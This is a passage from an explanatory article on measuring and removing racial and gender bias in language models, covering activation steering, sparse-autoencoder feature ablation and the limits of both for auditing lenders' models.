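| Average difference between known and unknown names | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Average difference between known and unknown names | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Single feature for unknown names | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Single feature for known names | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |

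The first row shows that a set of features can pass both tests. The middle two rows are closer to the mortgage study because, like μ, they use an average difference between two groups. In Llama, installing that difference reproduced most of the behaviour, but removing it had little effect. The model may have had the same information elsewhere, or its later layers may have compensated. If a stereotype worked like this, a developer could find a direction that produces it, delete that direction and still have a biased model, much as Johnson predicts.

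A low removal fraction therefore can't prove that a model doesn't use a feature. Che and Li add a test for this, called rescue, in which they disrupt an earlier layer, restore the feature later in the model and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Rescue restored 26% of the behaviour in Llama, which suggests somewhat more use than removal did. The scores also depend on how researchers write the new value into the model. With a different method, the installation fraction for the verb features fell from 0.95 to 0.80. Che and Li did not test any social bias, so their results are a reason for caution about the method but not direct evidence about the mortgage model.

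### What a push of 40 times can prove

By Che and Li's standards, the mortgage study shows control and an association, though the association may be with something about the names other than race. It can't show sufficiency or use, because the fractions that measure them both divide by the natural difference in behaviour. That difference was only two applications in 1,500, which leaves almost nothing for the feature to explain. Che and Li run their tests only when the natural difference is reliably above zero.

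A k of 1 would move an application from the average for White-associated names to the average for Black-associated names. The researchers didn't steer at that strength, but swapping the name is in effect the same experiment, and it didn't change the approval rate. Since μ is about 1% of the size of the activations at layer 24, a k of 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the activations, a far bigger change than swapping any name makes.

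The steering shows that a large enough change to the activations along this direction can change the model's decision. That could happen because the model has a suppressed prejudice, or because the large change disrupted the calculations of a model with no prejudice, especially since it had to answer "A" or "B" regardless. To support the first explanation, researchers would need to find the mechanism that suppresses the prejudice and show that switching it off makes the model treat the two groups differently.

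They could also measure how far realistic applications move along μ. A name is a single cue, but a real application might also include the applicant's own letter, former schools, a church and an address. If several cues together moved some applications as far as a k of 5 does, the steering results would be relevant to real applicants. They could also run the exchange tests on a decision where social cues do change the answer, as dialect did when models had to choose between convicting and acquitting a speaker.

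### Removing a stereotype but keeping the knowledge

Deleting features that contribute to a stereotype could also damage knowledge that the model needs. For example, a translation program should know that "Lakisha" is usually a woman's name, but it has no reason to link the name with a particular job. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether such knowledge can be separated from stereotypes in Gemma 2 9B.

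They adapted the word test of Bai and colleagues. The model received eight words at a time and had to write a label after each. For 400 first names, the label was a race or a sex, and the answers could be right or wrong. For 41 jobs, such as nurse, sheriff and engineer, no race or sex is correct, so the researchers measured how unevenly the model assigned the labels:

bias = sum over all groups of P(group) × log [P(group) / R(group)].

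P is a group's share of the answers, and R is the share it would get in an equal split. With logarithms to base 2, a job that the model always gave to the same one of four races would score 2, and a job divided equally among them would score 0. Like the word-vector test, this measure can't separate prejudice from accurate knowledge of who does which job.

Shan and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to find features and tried four ways of choosing which ones to switch off: the 100 features in each layer with the most influence on the model's answer, the 100 that correlated best with the group, the features in both sets, and the features only in the first set. The table shows the results when they chose the features using names and tested the model on both names and jobs.

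| Features switched off | Race of names correct | Racial bias on jobs | Sex of names correct | Gender bias on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Most influence on the answer | 92.9% | 0.599 | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Best correlation with the group | 95.2% | 1.125 | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| In both sets | 95.1% | 1.784 | 87.5% | 0.688 |
| Influence only | 93.1% | 0.615 | 88.1% | 0.638 |

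Switching off the most influential features cut racial bias by 34% but lowered the model's accuracy at matching names to groups by only two points. This is modest evidence against Resnik's view that developers can't remove the stereotypes without also removing the knowledge.

Switching off the features that tracked race best made racial bias worse. Nearly all of the reduction in bias came from switching off influential features outside that set. Shan and Mueller found that the most influential features responded to things like dates, technical terms and computer code. They suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and connects competence with particular groups. If so, this would be a case of what Johnson calls the Proxy Problem, in which a system that can't use race relies on something correlated with it, such as a postcode.

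That explanation is speculative. The model was writing a strictly formatted list, and features for dates and code might simply help it keep to the format. Switching off the influential features made the output about 30% less predictable on average, by the researchers' measure, but switching off those behind the 34% cut made it only 3.4% less predictable. A somewhat impaired model might also spread its labels more evenly, which would look like less bias.

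The researchers also tested the model on a more natural task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. On 240 sentences where the right answer contradicts a stereotype about an occupation, switching off the influential features for gender and jobs raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. This is encouraging, since disrupting the model shouldn't by itself make it more accurate. But switching off any of the other three sets raised accuracy to between 78.3% and 78.9%, so the choice of set hardly mattered. Switching off the same number of random features would show whether the choice of features matters at all.

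Other results suggest that no single set of features contains the bias. Switching off the influential race features made the model's answers less skewed for engineers and sheriffs but more skewed for janitors and carpenters. For the education that each job requires, the same method made the model answer "Bachelor" for almost every job and moved its answers 75% further from the real US figures, while switching off the features that correlated with education brought them 31% closer. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every way of choosing which features to switch off made racial bias worse.

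### What auditors should test

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing a model's outputs isn't enough, because a model that passes today might behave differently after an update or in response to a new kind of prompt. They point out that the EU's AI Act calls for measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias, and propose that regulators could require companies to add group differences like μ to a model's activations and show that its decisions don't change.

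The worry is reasonable, but a model that treats everyone alike could fail the proposed test, because a large enough push in almost any direction might change a decision. A fair version would use only values that occur in real applications and compare μ with random directions of the same length. The test could also miss a biased model, since a bias spread over many features, or one that exists in several forms, might not respond to one average difference. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't clear a model just because a sparse autoencoder found no feature for race. Tripathy and Buckmann give a similar warning.

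Output audits measure what happens to applicants, so they should remain the main test. But they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The mortgage prompt was a short form with a one-letter answer. A lender might instead paste in an applicant's emails and ask for a summary, and the model's response to dialect could then affect the outcome.

Changing only the name also can't reveal discrimination through proxies. Both applicants in each pair had the same county, income and credit score, so a model that marked down every applicant from mostly Black counties would have passed. To catch this, auditors need to compare outcomes across real groups of applicants and then decide which differences are justified. Johnson argues that this decision can't be purely technical, because past discrimination has shaped the facts that make a prediction accurate. Income and credit history help predict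 whether someone will repay a loan, but they also reflect who had access to good jobs and cheap credit.

Internal tests are most useful for deciding what to examine next. If shifting the activations in a particular direction changes the model's decisions, auditors can search for ordinary documents that cause the same shift and check whether the applicants in those documents do worse. After a developer claims to have removed a bias, auditors can repeat the output tests with different wording, answer formats and occupations, because the bias may survive in a form that the first test didn't detect.
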